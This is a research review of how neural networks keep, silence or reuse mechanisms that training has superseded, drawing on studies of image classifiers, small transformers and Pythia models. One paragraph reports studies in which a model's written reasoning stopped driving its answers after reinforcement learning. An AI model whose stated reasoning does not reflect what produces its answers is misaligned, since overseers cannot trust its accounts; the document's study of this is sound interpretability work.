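A more mundane explanation is that the first epoch is a bad time to interfere with training. Ranadive and colleagues also tried rewarding selectivity early in training, and this hurt performance too. Both the penalty and the reward made the network predict some classes too often during the first few epochs. The size of the penalty alone can't explain the harm, because the same penalty does little harm later in training, when the classification loss is smaller and the penalty weighs relatively more. But an untrained network might respond badly to many strong constraints, and a comparison with a penalty on an unrelated property would help show whether selectivity is special.

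### Whether the late selectivity is a remnant

Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in a finished network are a vestige of early training. Their experiments support the claims that selectivity (or at least freedom from the penalty) matters early and that it matters little later. The claim that the late selectivity is left over from the early peak has weaker support.

The measurements are averages over modules and layers, so they don't show whether the neurons selective at epoch 90 are the same ones that were selective at epoch 1. Some could have lost selectivity while others gained it. Tracking individual neurons across the saved checkpoints would settle this.

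Results from two smaller networks give a more specific reason for doubt. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, only modules 6 and 7 showed the early rise in selectivity. Modules 4 and 5 did not, but they ended at about the same level as in ResNet-50, so a network evidently doesn't need an early peak to reach that level in those modules. Some of the final selectivity may come from the index itself, which compares a neuron's activation for the class that activates it most with its average activation for the rest. With a thousand classes, one will nearly always be somewhat above average. An index of 0.25 means that the top class activates the neuron only 1.7 times as strongly as the others do on average.

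The index also can't distinguish an inert leftover from a decaying one. If all of a neuron's activations shrink to a hundredth of their former size, μ_max and μ_rest shrink together and the index hardly changes. A flat curve in the later epochs therefore shows that the neurons keep their preferences, but not whether their influence on the next layer is steady.

All of these experiments used image classifiers. The suppression result held in ResNet18 and ResNet34, where a penalty applied from epoch 0 again did more harm than one applied from epoch 5. But Ranadive and colleagues caution that language models may differ. N-gram behaviour is a different kind of early solution from a preference for cats.

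### Why training can leave a harmless part in place

Only weight decay acts on a part that has no effect on the training loss. The ResNet-50 runs used an initial learning rate of 0.1, a decay coefficient of 0.0001 and momentum of 0.9. Momentum carries part of each update into later steps, and at 0.9 it multiplies the update's total effect by ten. A weight in such a part would therefore halve in about 6,900 steps, or 1.4 epochs, at the initial learning rate, and more slowly at any lower rate. At the initial rate, weight decay could shrink a completely useless neuron's weights to almost nothing early in a 90-epoch run.

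However, uniform shrinkage wouldn't lower the selectivity index, so the gradient probably caused most of the middle modules' decline in selectivity by changing what the neurons responded to. The decline may then have stopped because the remaining selectivity no longer affected the loss.

The leftover may therefore be a useless property of a useful neuron. A neuron with an index of 0.25 responds to many classes and can carry information about all of them. The gradient will maintain such a neuron because it is useful in other ways, and its mild preference for one class can persist along with it. A leftover can also hurt accuracy on new images. The gradient follows the training loss, so it does not directly remove something that causes only this harm. This may be why ResNet18 did better on its test set when Leavitt and Morcos suppressed some of its selectivity.

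A related claim concerns the reasoning that language models write before answering, which is an output rather than a component. *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning, which makes highly rewarded responses more likely, also reinforces any reasoning that happens to accompany a right answer, and gives the model no incentive to drop it once it can answer without it. The evidence comes from *Do models say what they learn?* (2025), in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to approve loans for Canadians and reject Americans. The model followed this rule 99.5 per cent of the time, and 73.6 or 81.3 per cent of the time, depending on the prompt, when it had to answer immediately. But when the researchers kept the written reasoning and switched the applicant's nationality, about 85 per cent of the answers stayed the same, so the model mostly followed the text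 when it was there. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) found that answers came to depend less on the reasoning in 19 of 40 tasks, and that where the dependence ended up low, training without reasoning worked about as well. Reasoning can become unnecessary only on tasks that a model can solve in a single pass. On mathematics benchmarks, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) found in *Ceiling of a Task* that erasing the reasoning lowered open models' accuracy by 52 to 82 percentage points. A penalty on length would probably remove the surplus text, much as weight decay can remove surplus weights.

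### An early aid that stays in use

The persistence view assumes that networks outgrow the parts that helped them early. They don't always, as Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Training Trajectories Determine Circuit Removability in Annealable Soft-Prior Transformers*, found with small transformers. They gave each attention head a built-in aid, a table of learned numbers that raises or lowers its attention to a token according to how far away the token is. A gate g between 0 and 1 controls how much the table counts:

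attention score = (score from the tokens' contents) + g · (table entry for the distance)

A second aid, based on the tokens' identities, made almost no difference. The main task was associative recall, in which the network sees pairs of keys and values and must give the value that belongs to a key. Networks trained with the aid freely available answered 77.2 per cent of the questions correctly, but only 9.5 per cent when Yang and colleagues set the gate to zero after training. Other training schedules gave very different results.

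| Treatment of the aid during training | Accuracy without the aid |
|---|---|
| Available throughout | 9.5% |
| Absent throughout | 9.1% |
| Half strength to step 600, faded to zero by step 1,050, then absent to step 3,600 | 73.4% |
| Removed abruptly at step 600 | 9.7% |
| Removed abruptly at step 1,050 | 29.3% |
| Available throughout, then 2,550 extra steps without it | 17.8% |

Without the aid, the networks couldn't learn the task from scratch. With it, they learned a solution that depended on it, and extra training after its removal barely helped. They developed a solution that worked without the aid only when it was withdrawn gradually. In the three networks that Yang and colleagues examined in detail, the attention heads responsible for that solution became important around steps 1,200 to 1,500, after the aid was gone.

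This makes it harder to infer a part's present role from its history. The aid was useful early under both ordinary training and gradual withdrawal, but it became dispensable only under gradual withdrawal. Unlike this aid, selective neurons in ResNet-50 lost importance without the network being forced to manage without them. The difference may depend on whether the network can easily learn the task another way. On a linear regression task that the networks could learn without the aid, gradually withdrawing it led to only slightly lower error than never having it (0.065 against 0.072).

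Yang and colleagues used synthetic tasks and networks of at most four layers, and they designed the aid themselves, so it isn't a mechanism that training invented and then abandoned. But the networks that lost the aid gradually do contain an unusually clear leftover, the table. While the gate is at zero, the table has no effect on any output. It also receives no gradient, and weight decay at these settings would shrink it by only about 2.5 per cent over the remaining 2,550 steps, so it stays in the checkpoint almost unchanged. The table is harmless only while the gate stays shut. When Yang and colleagues reopened the gate, accuracy fell slightly in the small networks, from 73.4 to 69.4 per cent, and in a larger version it fell from 73.1 to 43.2 per cent.

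## The view that old mechanisms stay intact but silent

Yang and colleagues silenced their distance table by shutting a gate they had built themselves. According to the dormancy view, ordinary training can similarly silence a network's own early mechanisms, leaving them intact but without effect on familiar inputs. A dormant mechanism matters more than an inert one because it can take over when the inputs change.

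The simplest argument for this view is that once a mechanism stops affecting the training loss, only weight decay acts on it, so without weight decay it should stay intact.

### Three routes to silence

A mechanism can fall silent because its trigger no longer occurs. The trigger may be an internal signal that an earlier layer writes into the residual stream, so training can remove it even if the input text stays the same. Some heads are active only on certain inputs. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in Llama 2 7B, a language model from Meta, that is an attention sink on Wikipedia text but active on computer code. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) reports that setting the output of such a head to zero doesn't change the loss on Wikipedia text. But this head may specialise in code, and nothing suggests that it belongs to an abandoned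 mechanism.

Later layers can also stop using a mechanism's output. The best evidence comes from image classifiers that Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, trained on partly random labels. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images rose early and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels, so memorisation replaced the better solution. The hidden layers kept much of what the outputs had lost. Ketha and Ramaswamy computed one direction per class from the last hidden layer's activity on the corrupted training data, and used these directions as the network's final-layer weights. In most cases this improved test accuracy without further training, though ResNet-18 was an exception.

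However, the new final-layer weights differed from those the network had used at its early peak. The experiment therefore shows that the hidden layers still carried useful information, but not that the early mechanism was intact. A related method of reading the hidden layers did better than chance even before training. A more direct test would combine the final-layer weights from the early peak with the hidden layers from later in training.

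The remaining possibility is that another component cancels the old mechanism's effect. Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied something close to this in Pythia. They used prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary". At step 2,000, Pythia 160M scored the right name above the repeated one on only 32 per cent of prompts, partly because a group of 21 attention heads copied the repeated name into the prediction. Another head later learned to lower that name's score. It gave less than 1 per cent of its attention to the second "John" at step 2,000, 85 per cent at step 3,000 and 93 per cent at the end of training. When Dahiya and Blondin put this head's final weights into the step 2,000 checkpoint, the right name then scored higher on average.

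If the copying heads still promoted the wrong name as strongly as before, disabling the suppressing head in the finished model should bring the wrong preference back. But the model still preferred the right name on 78 per cent of prompts, although other heads also suppress the repeated name and may have compensated. Replacing the copying heads' outputs clearly helped at step 2,000 but helped much less later, and in this model the heads eventually became useful as a group. Cancellation may therefore have been a temporary stage before they took on a new role.

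An old mechanism can also stay active after it stops determining the answer. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on data with an easy feature that usually agreed with the label and a harder one that always did. The networks used largely separate neurons for the two features. After the networks learned the harder feature, the neurons for the easy one and their weights to the output remained. These neurons still contributed to the score, but the neurons for the harder feature outweighed them.

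### Two rules that agree on every training example

The most direct evidence for dormancy comes from *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025), co-written by Naomi Saphra, whose essay urged researchers to look for vestiges. The team trained small transformers to label strings of up to 40 brackets as true or false. Two rules fit the training data perfectly. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to come after the opening bracket it closes.

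| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | First symbol alone | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | true | true | true | yes |
| ((() | false | false | true | yes |
| )))( | false | false | false | yes |
|)( | true | false | true | no |
| ))(( | true | false | false | no |

Every training string satisfies both rules or neither. To find out which rule a network had learned, Li and colleagues tested it on 1,000 strings not seen in training, with equal counts but improper nesting. A network that counts should label all of them true, and one that checks nesting should label all of them false.

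The researchers trained 270 networks with one, two or three layers, two or four attention heads per layer, and a weight decay coefficient of 0, 0.001 or 0.01. Each of the 18 combinations had 15 runs, one for each pairing of five sets of starting weights with three orders of the data. All 270 networks classified at least 99 per cent of familiar strings correctly.

On the unfamiliar strings, many networks at least approximately followed one of the two rules. A third cluster instead called a string true if it began with an opening bracket and false if it began with a closing one, and the networks in this cluster gave nearly identical answers to individual strings. They can't have used this heuristic alone on familiar strings, because its accuracy there would be only about 75 per cent. It gets every true string right, since a properly nested string must start with an opening bracket, but only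 half of the false ones.

Li and colleagues suggest that the heuristic comes from a vestigial circuit, which the network needed early in training and later learned to suppress only on familiar strings. They give two reasons.

The cluster appears only among one-layer networks trained without weight decay, where it contains 18 of the 30. All 60 one-layer networks trained with weight decay ended up counting. One would expect this pattern if weight decay removes dormant circuits.

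Other one-layer networks seem to show the same behaviour temporarily during training. Their accuracy on the unfamiliar strings, scored by the nesting rule, stays near 55 per cent for a while before they settle on counting. The first-symbol heuristic gives that accuracy because about 55 per cent of those strings begin with a closing bracket.

The agreement between networks is also unlikely to be chance. No training example shows how to treat a string like "))((", yet 18 separate runs came to treat it the same way. A shared early heuristic would explain this.

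### Whether the first-symbol circuit is a leftover

Li and colleagues present the vestigial circuit as a hypothesis and did not isolate it. Their ablations target attention in two- and three-layer networks, none of which follow the first-symbol heuristic. The evidence for the one-layer networks is entirely behavioural.

The evidence about the order of events also doesn't show that the first-symbol heuristic ever determined the outputs on the training data, as a superseded mechanism must have done. If it did, there should be an early period when the networks classified about 75 per cent of familiar strings correctly and judged them by their first symbol. But Li and colleagues chart the phases only for checkpoints with at least 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings, and the heuristic alone could not have produced that accuracy. The phases show only that first-symbol behaviour on unfamiliar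 strings can come before counting.

Identifying the phases is also uncertain. Li and colleagues could check answers string by string at only five saved checkpoints, and elsewhere they inferred the heuristic from an accuracy near 55 per cent. At the saved checkpoints, one-layer networks with an accuracy of 54 to 56 per cent almost always judged by the first symbol. Deeper networks passed through the same range without doing so, so accuracy alone isn't enough to identify the heuristic.

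A rival explanation needs no leftover at all. The final mechanism may compute a single rule, "equal counts and an opening bracket at the start", which fits all the training data and gives exactly the observed answers on unfamiliar strings. A network could implement it with a simple score:

score = s − |o − c|

Here s is +1 if the string starts with an opening bracket and −1 if it starts with a closing one, and o and c are the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The network answers "true" when the score is positive. All the strings have even length, so unequal counts differ by at least 2, which makes the score −1 or lower whatever the first symbol is. A properly nested string scores +1. On the unfamiliar strings the counts are equal, so the score equals s and the answer depends only on the first symbol.

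On familiar strings, this hypothetical network uses the first-symbol part to supply the +1 it needs to label nested strings true. A constant +1 would work just as well on the training data and would turn the mechanism into plain counting. The rival explanation can therefore account for both of Li and colleagues' observations. If the constant needs less weight, weight decay may favour it, and a network may use the combined rule for a while before reaching plain counting.

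The two explanations could describe the same weights. They differ over whether the first-symbol part once determined the answers to familiar strings without the count. If it did, and the count later joined it in a combined rule, "reused" would describe the part better than "dormant". To settle this, researchers would need to find the first-symbol part in a checkpoint from before the networks reached 99 per cent accuracy and follow the same weights to the end of training.

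The 18 networks might also have been partway through a temporary phase when training stopped. Each run used 200,000 different strings five times, for a million examples in total, and some of the 270 networks needed up to 900,000 examples to settle at 99 per cent accuracy on familiar strings. The other 12 one-layer networks without weight decay ended up counting, and Li and colleagues' charts show apparent first-symbol phases in such networks. So the first-symbol behaviour can disappear without weight decay, which counts against the idea that a silenced circuit remains until weight decay removes it. Longer runs would show whether the 18 networks keep the heuristic.

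The dormancy view explains the first-symbol networks, but so does a final rule that happens to generalise to unfamiliar strings in this way. The behaviour is well established, but whether it comes from a superseded mechanism is still conjecture.

### Other cases

Few other studies from 2025 or 2026 report an early heuristic that reappears on unfamiliar inputs, and none of the closest cases traces a superseded mechanism from when it was active to when it returned.

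One example comes from fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two chat models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B". They compared four training methods and examined the results using a small circuit of attention heads already known to carry such hints to the answer. Two of the methods train the model to keep its residual stream or its attention the same with and without the hint. Models trained with these two methods followed wrong hints at least 80 per cent less often when the hint came first, as in training, but only 14 to 28 per cent less often when it came after the answer options.

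The old circuit was still there. Resetting its heads to their values on a prompt without the hint corrected 60 to 91 per cent of the remaining errors caused by hints, across all four methods, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12 per cent. For the two methods that match internal activity, the main changes were in layers before the circuit, so training may have weakened the signal that triggers it. This resembles the first route to silence and shows how an old behaviour can survive in conditions that training didn't cover. But the circuit still caused errors on some familiar prompts, so training had only partly silenced it, and no new mechanism had clearly superseded it.

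*From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) found a similar pattern in model behaviour. The study prompted language models for longer lists of facts than they could correctly complete. After 2 to 4 billion training tokens, Pythia 6.9B mostly repeated itself. Later checkpoints gave more correct answers and more invented ones. Yet when a trained model ran out of answers within a single long list, it tended to move from invented facts back to repetition. This could be an early mechanism taking over when later ones produce no answer. It could equally be how the later mechanisms behave when the model is uncertain, and the study did not trace the circuits involved.

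Small transformers that stop relying on a shortcut offer a contrast. In *When Data Imbalance Helps*, Chou and Hoang (2026) trained networks to classify the sum of five numbers as odd or even. In 90 per cent of the training examples, the largest number alone gave the right answer. With a weight decay coefficient of 0.1, 23 of 30 two-layer networks with two heads per layer eventually correctly classified every test example on which this shortcut fails. With a coefficient of 0.4, 21 of 30 did so at some point, but 15 of those 21 later performed only about as well as the shortcut. The shortcut might have survived in a dormant form, or the networks might have relearned it, as in ungrokking.

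Chou and Hoang's analysis of individual heads suggests that an old head became part of the new solution, rather than going dormant or being replaced by a separate circuit. In networks that learned the true rule, a head that had served the shortcut appeared to change until it supported correct answers on both kinds of example. This evidence is correlational.

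## The view that old parts are reused by the new solution

In Chou and Hoang's parity networks, a head that had served a shortcut later appeared to support the correct rule. The reuse view holds that this is common. Gradient descent works in small steps, so it may adapt an existing head more quickly than it can build a new one. A part that no longer shows its old behaviour may then look unused even though the new mechanism depends on it.

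*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence. The researchers followed a small transformer as it replaced one strategy with another. The two strategies competed for the network's first layer and shared its second, hence "coopetition", a game theory term for rivals that also cooperate.

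### Two ways to name a character

The network has two layers of eight attention heads each, with no ordinary neurons in between. It learns to label drawings from Omniglot, a dataset of handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Singh and colleagues flipped and rotated the characters to increase their number to 12,984. They trained the network on 12,800 of these, each with its own permanent label.

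A training sequence contains two labelled drawings and then a final drawing, whose label the network must give. The final drawing always shows the same character as one of the first two, so the network can find the matching character and copy its label. This is in-context learning, which uses information in the input without changing the weights. The network can instead memorise which label belongs to which character.

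Four test sets distinguish these strategies. In the examples below, characters P, Q and R had the labels 24, 31 and 57 throughout training, and the final drawing shows P.

| Test set | Labels in the sequence | Answer from the context | Answer from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context | P is 0, Q is 1 | 0 | a guess |
| Pure memory | Q is 31, R is 57 | a guess | 24, although the sequence doesn't contain it |
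| Mixed | Q is 24, R is 57 | a guess | 24 |
| Flipped | P is 31, Q is 24 | 31 | 24 |

In-context learning appeared first and later vanished. The network could use both strategies from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. On the flipped set, it went from mostly copying the label in the context to always giving the memorised one.

The new strategy still depended on the sequence, however, because the network used its memory to choose between the labels shown there. When the right label was missing from the sequence, the network gave it only 0.08 per cent of the time, even in a run 16 times as long (random guessing among all the labels would give 0.008 per cent). On the mixed set, where the right label is present but next to the wrong character, it chose correctly between the two labels 98.7 per cent of the time. Singh and colleagues call this strategy context-constrained in-weights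 learning, though a simpler name is the stored-label strategy.

### Swapping layers between checkpoints

The in-context strategy uses an ordinary induction circuit, with previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second. At the final drawing, the induction heads copy the label that followed a similar drawing. Under the stored-label strategy, the second-layer heads still attend to a label and copy it. But in the first layer, heads that used to attend from each label to the drawing before it now attend to the label itself. Singh and colleagues suspect that these heads convert each label into something like a typical drawing of its character. They could not verify this directly, but it would explain why the second layer needs so little change. Under both strategies, the second layer compares the final drawing with what the first layer has written at each label.

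Singh and colleagues tested this account by combining layers from different checkpoints of the same run. They first put the final second layer and output matrix into each earlier checkpoint. After the flat stretch at the start of training, the combined networks behaved almost exactly as the originals had, including the rise and fall of in-context learning. So the second layer from a network that used stored labels, when paired with an earlier first layer, worked about as well for in-context learning as that checkpoint's own second layer.

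They then did the reverse, pairing the first layer from one checkpoint with second layers from later ones. The network still behaved as it had at the first layer's checkpoint, so the switch between strategies happens in the first layer.

This is the clearest known case of reuse. The second-layer heads belonged to the superseded mechanism and now produce the new mechanism's answers. A test for induction behaviour alone would miss this, because on the flipped set the heads' attention moves from the label that induction would choose to the other one, so the induction heads seem to have disappeared.

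### Inheritance or a shared route

The final strategy depends heavily on the first layer. In an attention head, the query vector at the current position and the key vectors at earlier positions determine where the head attends, and the value vectors determine what it passes on. Singh and colleagues removed the first layer's contribution to each kind of vector in turn and measured accuracy on the mixed set, where guessing gives 50 per cent.

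| Second-layer vectors without first-layer input | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

A one-layer network learned the stored-label strategy just as well as the two-layer network. The task therefore doesn't require the two-layer network's dependence on first-layer input to the keys and values. Induction circuits also need this input, so the stored-label strategy might have inherited the dependence from in-context learning.

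Other experiments count against inheritance. In one, Singh and colleagues prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, so in-context learning never appeared. The stored-label strategy still developed on nearly the same schedule, so it does not need in-context learning to appear first.

They also trained a network only on sequences like those in the mixed set, where in-context learning is useless. They then froze second layers from this run inside new networks and trained the remaining weights on sequences with randomly reassigned labels, which only in-context learning can solve. The new networks learned to solve these sequences only when the frozen layer came from between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into the run. A second layer that can support induction therefore forms as a network learns the stored-label strategy, even if the network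 has never learned in context.

The later strategy, which relies on stored labels, can help the earlier one, in-context learning, to appear. When Singh and colleagues trained a network from scratch on the reassigned labels, it made very slow progress, although in-context learning was the only possible solution. It learned quickly when they gave it the second layer from a network that had finished standard training. In the standard run, in-context learning probably appeared early because the network was already building a second layer that both strategies could use. However, networks that had fully learned the stored-label strategy did not acquire in-context learning when training switched to the standard sequences.

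The dependence on the first layer is therefore more likely to come from how two-layer networks learn the stored-label strategy than from their earlier in-context learning. History may still have some effect, because the standard network's final second layer could support in-context learning, while late second layers from the run on mixed sequences could not. The standard network may have kept this ability because it had once used it, or because its training sequences continued to permit both strategies. Testing the network with blocked previous-token attention could distinguish these explanations, since it trained on the standard sequences but never learned in context. If its final second layer also supports in-context learning, history is not needed to explain the difference.

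### A model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reproduced the rise and fall of in-context learning with a much simpler system, in which gradient descent adjusts four vectors, a, b, c and d. Writing A, B, C and D for their fixed targets, the loss is

L = (‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) · ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α · ‖a⊗d‖²

The expression a⊗b⊗c is a table of all the products of one entry from a, one from b and one from c. If one of the three vectors is badly wrong, the table is far from its target, much as a circuit fails if one of its parts is missing.

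‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² is the error of the in-context strategy. Vector a represents that strategy's own part of the first layer, and b and c represent the shared second layer. ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² is the error of the stored-label strategy, which uses d in place of a. Because the loss multiplies the two errors, reducing either one lowers the loss.

The constant μ gives the stored-label strategy a long-term advantage. If μ is above zero, a perfect stored-label strategy brings the product to zero, but a perfect in-context strategy still leaves some loss. The last term, α times the squared length of a times the squared length of d, represents the competition for the first layer by penalising the system for having both a and d at once.

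In the simulations, d has 160 entries and the other vectors have 20 each, so d learns more slowly and the in-context strategy forms first. The loss that remains because of μ keeps pushing d toward its target, and as d grows, the competition term drives a to zero. The vectors b and c, also parts of the old mechanism, remain because the new strategy reuses them. The decay of a doesn't require weight decay, which is absent from this loss and from the transformer training settings that Singh and colleagues list.

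Singh and colleagues built the sharing and the competition into the model, so its resemblance to the transformer is weak evidence for either. Its predictions are stronger evidence. In the simulations, the stored-label strategy briefly gets worse just as the in-context strategy is nearly complete, and the researchers then found the same dip in the transformer. The model also predicts that in-context learning will last if μ is zero, meaning that in-context learning is as accurate as the stored-label strategy in the long run. The researchers brought the transformer closer to this condition by making the matching drawing in the sequence identical to the final one. In-context learning then persisted, and it also showed no sign of fading in a 12-layer network trained this way.

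The switch depends on the setting. In the two-layer network, in-context learning appeared with only one of the three methods tested for encoding the order of the inputs. It never appeared with 1,600 characters and five drawings of each. With added layers of ordinary neurons and 12,800 characters with five drawings each, in-context learning faded and later returned. A strategy that seems superseded may therefore come back during ordinary training.

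### Function-vector heads in language models

Large language models also learn from context. Given a few words paired with their opposites, a model can supply the opposite of a new word. Copying alone can't produce this answer, because the answer isn't in the prompt.

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found a small set of attention heads that carry information about which task the examples demonstrate. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task, such as giving opposites. Then they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer demonstrated the task, and replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is the resulting gain:

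score = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, without replacement)

Both probabilities are for the shuffled prompts. Heads with high scores are function-vector heads, and the sum of their average outputs for a task is that task's function vector.

In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, Todd and colleagues built function vectors from ten attention heads and added them to the residual stream in prompts without examples. This raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5 to 57.5 per cent, counting only questions the model could answer when given ten examples. The vector for opposites also worked in ordinary sentences. After a phrase like "The word 'x' means", adding it raised the share of continuations containing the opposite from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent.

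Function-vector heads attend mainly to the answers in the examples, which resembles the attention of induction heads. But some function-vector heads don't show the induction pattern on other text with repeated tokens.

### Induction heads that change function

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, studied how the two types of head are related by comparing them in 12 finished language models and tracing them through eight checkpoints of each of seven Pythia models. To measure induction, they gave the models random sequences of tokens repeated once and measured each head's attention to the token that induction would copy.

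Induction heads appeared near step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads near step 16,000, though these timings are approximate because there were only eight checkpoints. Many heads that ended with high function-vector scores had strong induction scores early on, comparable to those of heads that remained induction heads. Their induction scores then gradually fell as their function-vector scores rose.

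Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that turned into an induction head. This is weaker evidence of a one-way development than it seems, because function-vector scores were low until about step 16,000, so no strong function-vector heads existed when the induction heads formed.

By the end of training, induction heads and function-vector heads were mostly separate. In seven of the 12 models, no head ranked in the top 2 per cent for both induction score and function-vector score. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The scores were still related, as a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than 90 to 95 per cent of all heads.

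Removing the strongest induction heads also removes some heads that carry function vectors, so Yin and Steinhardt ran a second set of ablations. When removing heads of one type, they spared the top 2 per cent of heads of the other type. They replaced the outputs of up to 20 per cent of a model's heads with averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing function-vector heads substantially lowered accuracy, while removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random heads. In the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types mattered about equally.

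The remaining induction heads are still useful. Yin and Steinhardt also measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which shows how much it gains from a longer context. In most models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads reduced this gain more than removing function-vector heads did. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that removing the induction heads that copy single tokens made models paraphrase text that they would otherwise have copied word for word.

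These models therefore still perform induction, although some of their heads stop doing so. Induction may have been superseded for tasks such as giving opposites, since accuracy on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks began to rise when induction heads appeared, long before function-vector heads did. But Yin and Steinhardt ablated heads only in finished models. Ablating heads earlier in training, for example at step 5,000, would show whether induction heads were responsible for the early accuracy.

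*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) confirmed much of this pattern in three models of up to 3 billion parameters. Function-vector heads again emerged later than induction heads and mattered more for learning from examples. One of the models grew from four layers to 36 during training by copying blocks of its own layers. Of its 12 strongest final induction heads, ten descended from two heads that were already strong before the first copying. This model also relied more on induction heads than a standard model did, for learning from examples and for predicting later tokens. The case doesn't show that ordinary training converts heads to a new function, because the engineers arranged the reuse by copying the heads and the copies continued to perform induction.

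### Two explanations of the change

The first of Yin and Steinhardt's two conjectures is that induction heads are an early version of function-vector heads. On this view, induction gives the model a simple way to use its context, and some heads stop using it once they develop something more effective. This fits the order of events and the falling induction scores, but it doesn't explain why some function-vector heads had low induction scores throughout training.

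Yin and Steinhardt's second conjecture is that function-vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. The induction score would then fall because the head divides its attention among several functions, and the old function would still be present. They object that removing function-vector heads without strong induction scores still does substantial damage, although the conjecture implies that such heads should matter less. This does not rule out the conjecture, because they spared only the top 2 per cent of induction heads, and a head just below that cutoff could still perform a good deal of induction. A better test would be to remove only the converted heads from a finished model and check whether it became worse at copying repeated text.

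Both conjectures leave open whether function-vector heads need induction heads as a starting point. Yin and Steinhardt suggested suppressing induction during training to find out. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran a version of this experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*. They trained one-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings but excluded from the loss every token that the model could have predicted by copying what followed an earlier occurrence of the same pair of tokens. This removed 31.7 per cent of the training signal and most of the incentive to copy.

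The altered model had one head with an induction score above 80 per cent, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. At step 5,000, the altered model correctly continued repeated random sequences 13.3 per cent of the time, compared with 93.7 per cent for the ordinary model. A control model with the same number of tokens left out at random reached 93.5 per cent, so the drop in copying came from which tokens were left out.

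Function-vector heads still developed, and ablations confirmed that they mattered for tasks whose answers can't be copied. On 34 such tasks, the altered model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6 per cent. Some of the ordinary model's score came from copying answers that appeared among the examples. When Şahin and colleagues excluded those answers from the prompts, the altered model scored higher than the ordinary one, at 22.1 per cent against 15.1. The two models also acquired the ability at similar points in training.

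As in the blocking experiment on the Omniglot network, researchers suppressed the earlier mechanism and the later one developed anyway. Induction heads may well turn into function-vector heads in ordinary training, but a model doesn't seem to need many strong induction heads to develop function-vector heads.

The experiment reduced induction but did not eliminate it, and the main results come from one random seed, although two further runs showed similar trends. Training also stopped at step 19,900, soon after the step at which Yin and Steinhardt first saw function-vector heads in Pythia. In their models, those heads grew stronger for more than 100,000 further steps, and the early induction heads could still make a difference over that longer period.

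Şahin and colleagues also found a hint that some heads may be suited to induction before training begins. They took a partly trained model's output from an early layer containing previous-token heads and inserted it into the same model at its random starting weights. The highest induction score among the untrained later heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122, and the three highest-scoring heads were among the five strongest induction heads at the end of training. If the starting weights also make some of the same heads suited to function vectors, those heads could acquire both functions one after the other without the first helping the second to develop.

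## Does weight decay clear away what is no longer needed?

Weight decay pulls an old head's weights toward zero at every step, whether or not a new mechanism reuses the head. On the removal view, this pull eventually clears superseded mechanisms out of a network. Those who think old parts persist or lie dormant can accept that this pull exists but argue that it is often too slow to matter, or that the gradient keeps the old parts in place. The speed of decay depends on settings that engineers publish, so simple arithmetic can settle part of the dispute.

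### How long an unused weight survives

Suppose a weight no longer affects the loss, so its gradient is zero. After many steps of weight decay, this much of it remains:

fraction left ≈ exp(−λ · S)

where λ is the decay coefficient and S is the sum of the learning rates over those steps. The table applies this formula to published settings. Its figures are arithmetic, not measurements, and they ignore gradients entirely.

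| Training run | Peak learning rate | Decay coefficient | Steps to halve at the peak rate | Weight left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grokking on addition modulo 113 | 0.001 | 1 | 693 | 1% after the 4,600 steps of cleanup |
| Pythia 160M | 0.0006 | 0.01 | 116,000 | 63% after the full 143,000 steps |
| Pythia 1B | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 231,000 | 79% after the full 143,000 steps |
| Pythia 1B if the coefficient were 0.1 | 0.0003 | 0.1 | 23,100 | 10% after the full 143,000 steps |

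In the addition network, weight decay is fast enough to explain the cleanup phase. The circuit formation phase before it lasted 8,000 steps, long enough for decay to shrink an unsupported weight to 0.03 per cent of its size, yet the memorised table was still spoiling the network's answers to test pairs when that phase ended. The gradient must therefore have supported the table for most of that time. When cleanup happened depended on when that support failed, after which decay removed the table quickly.

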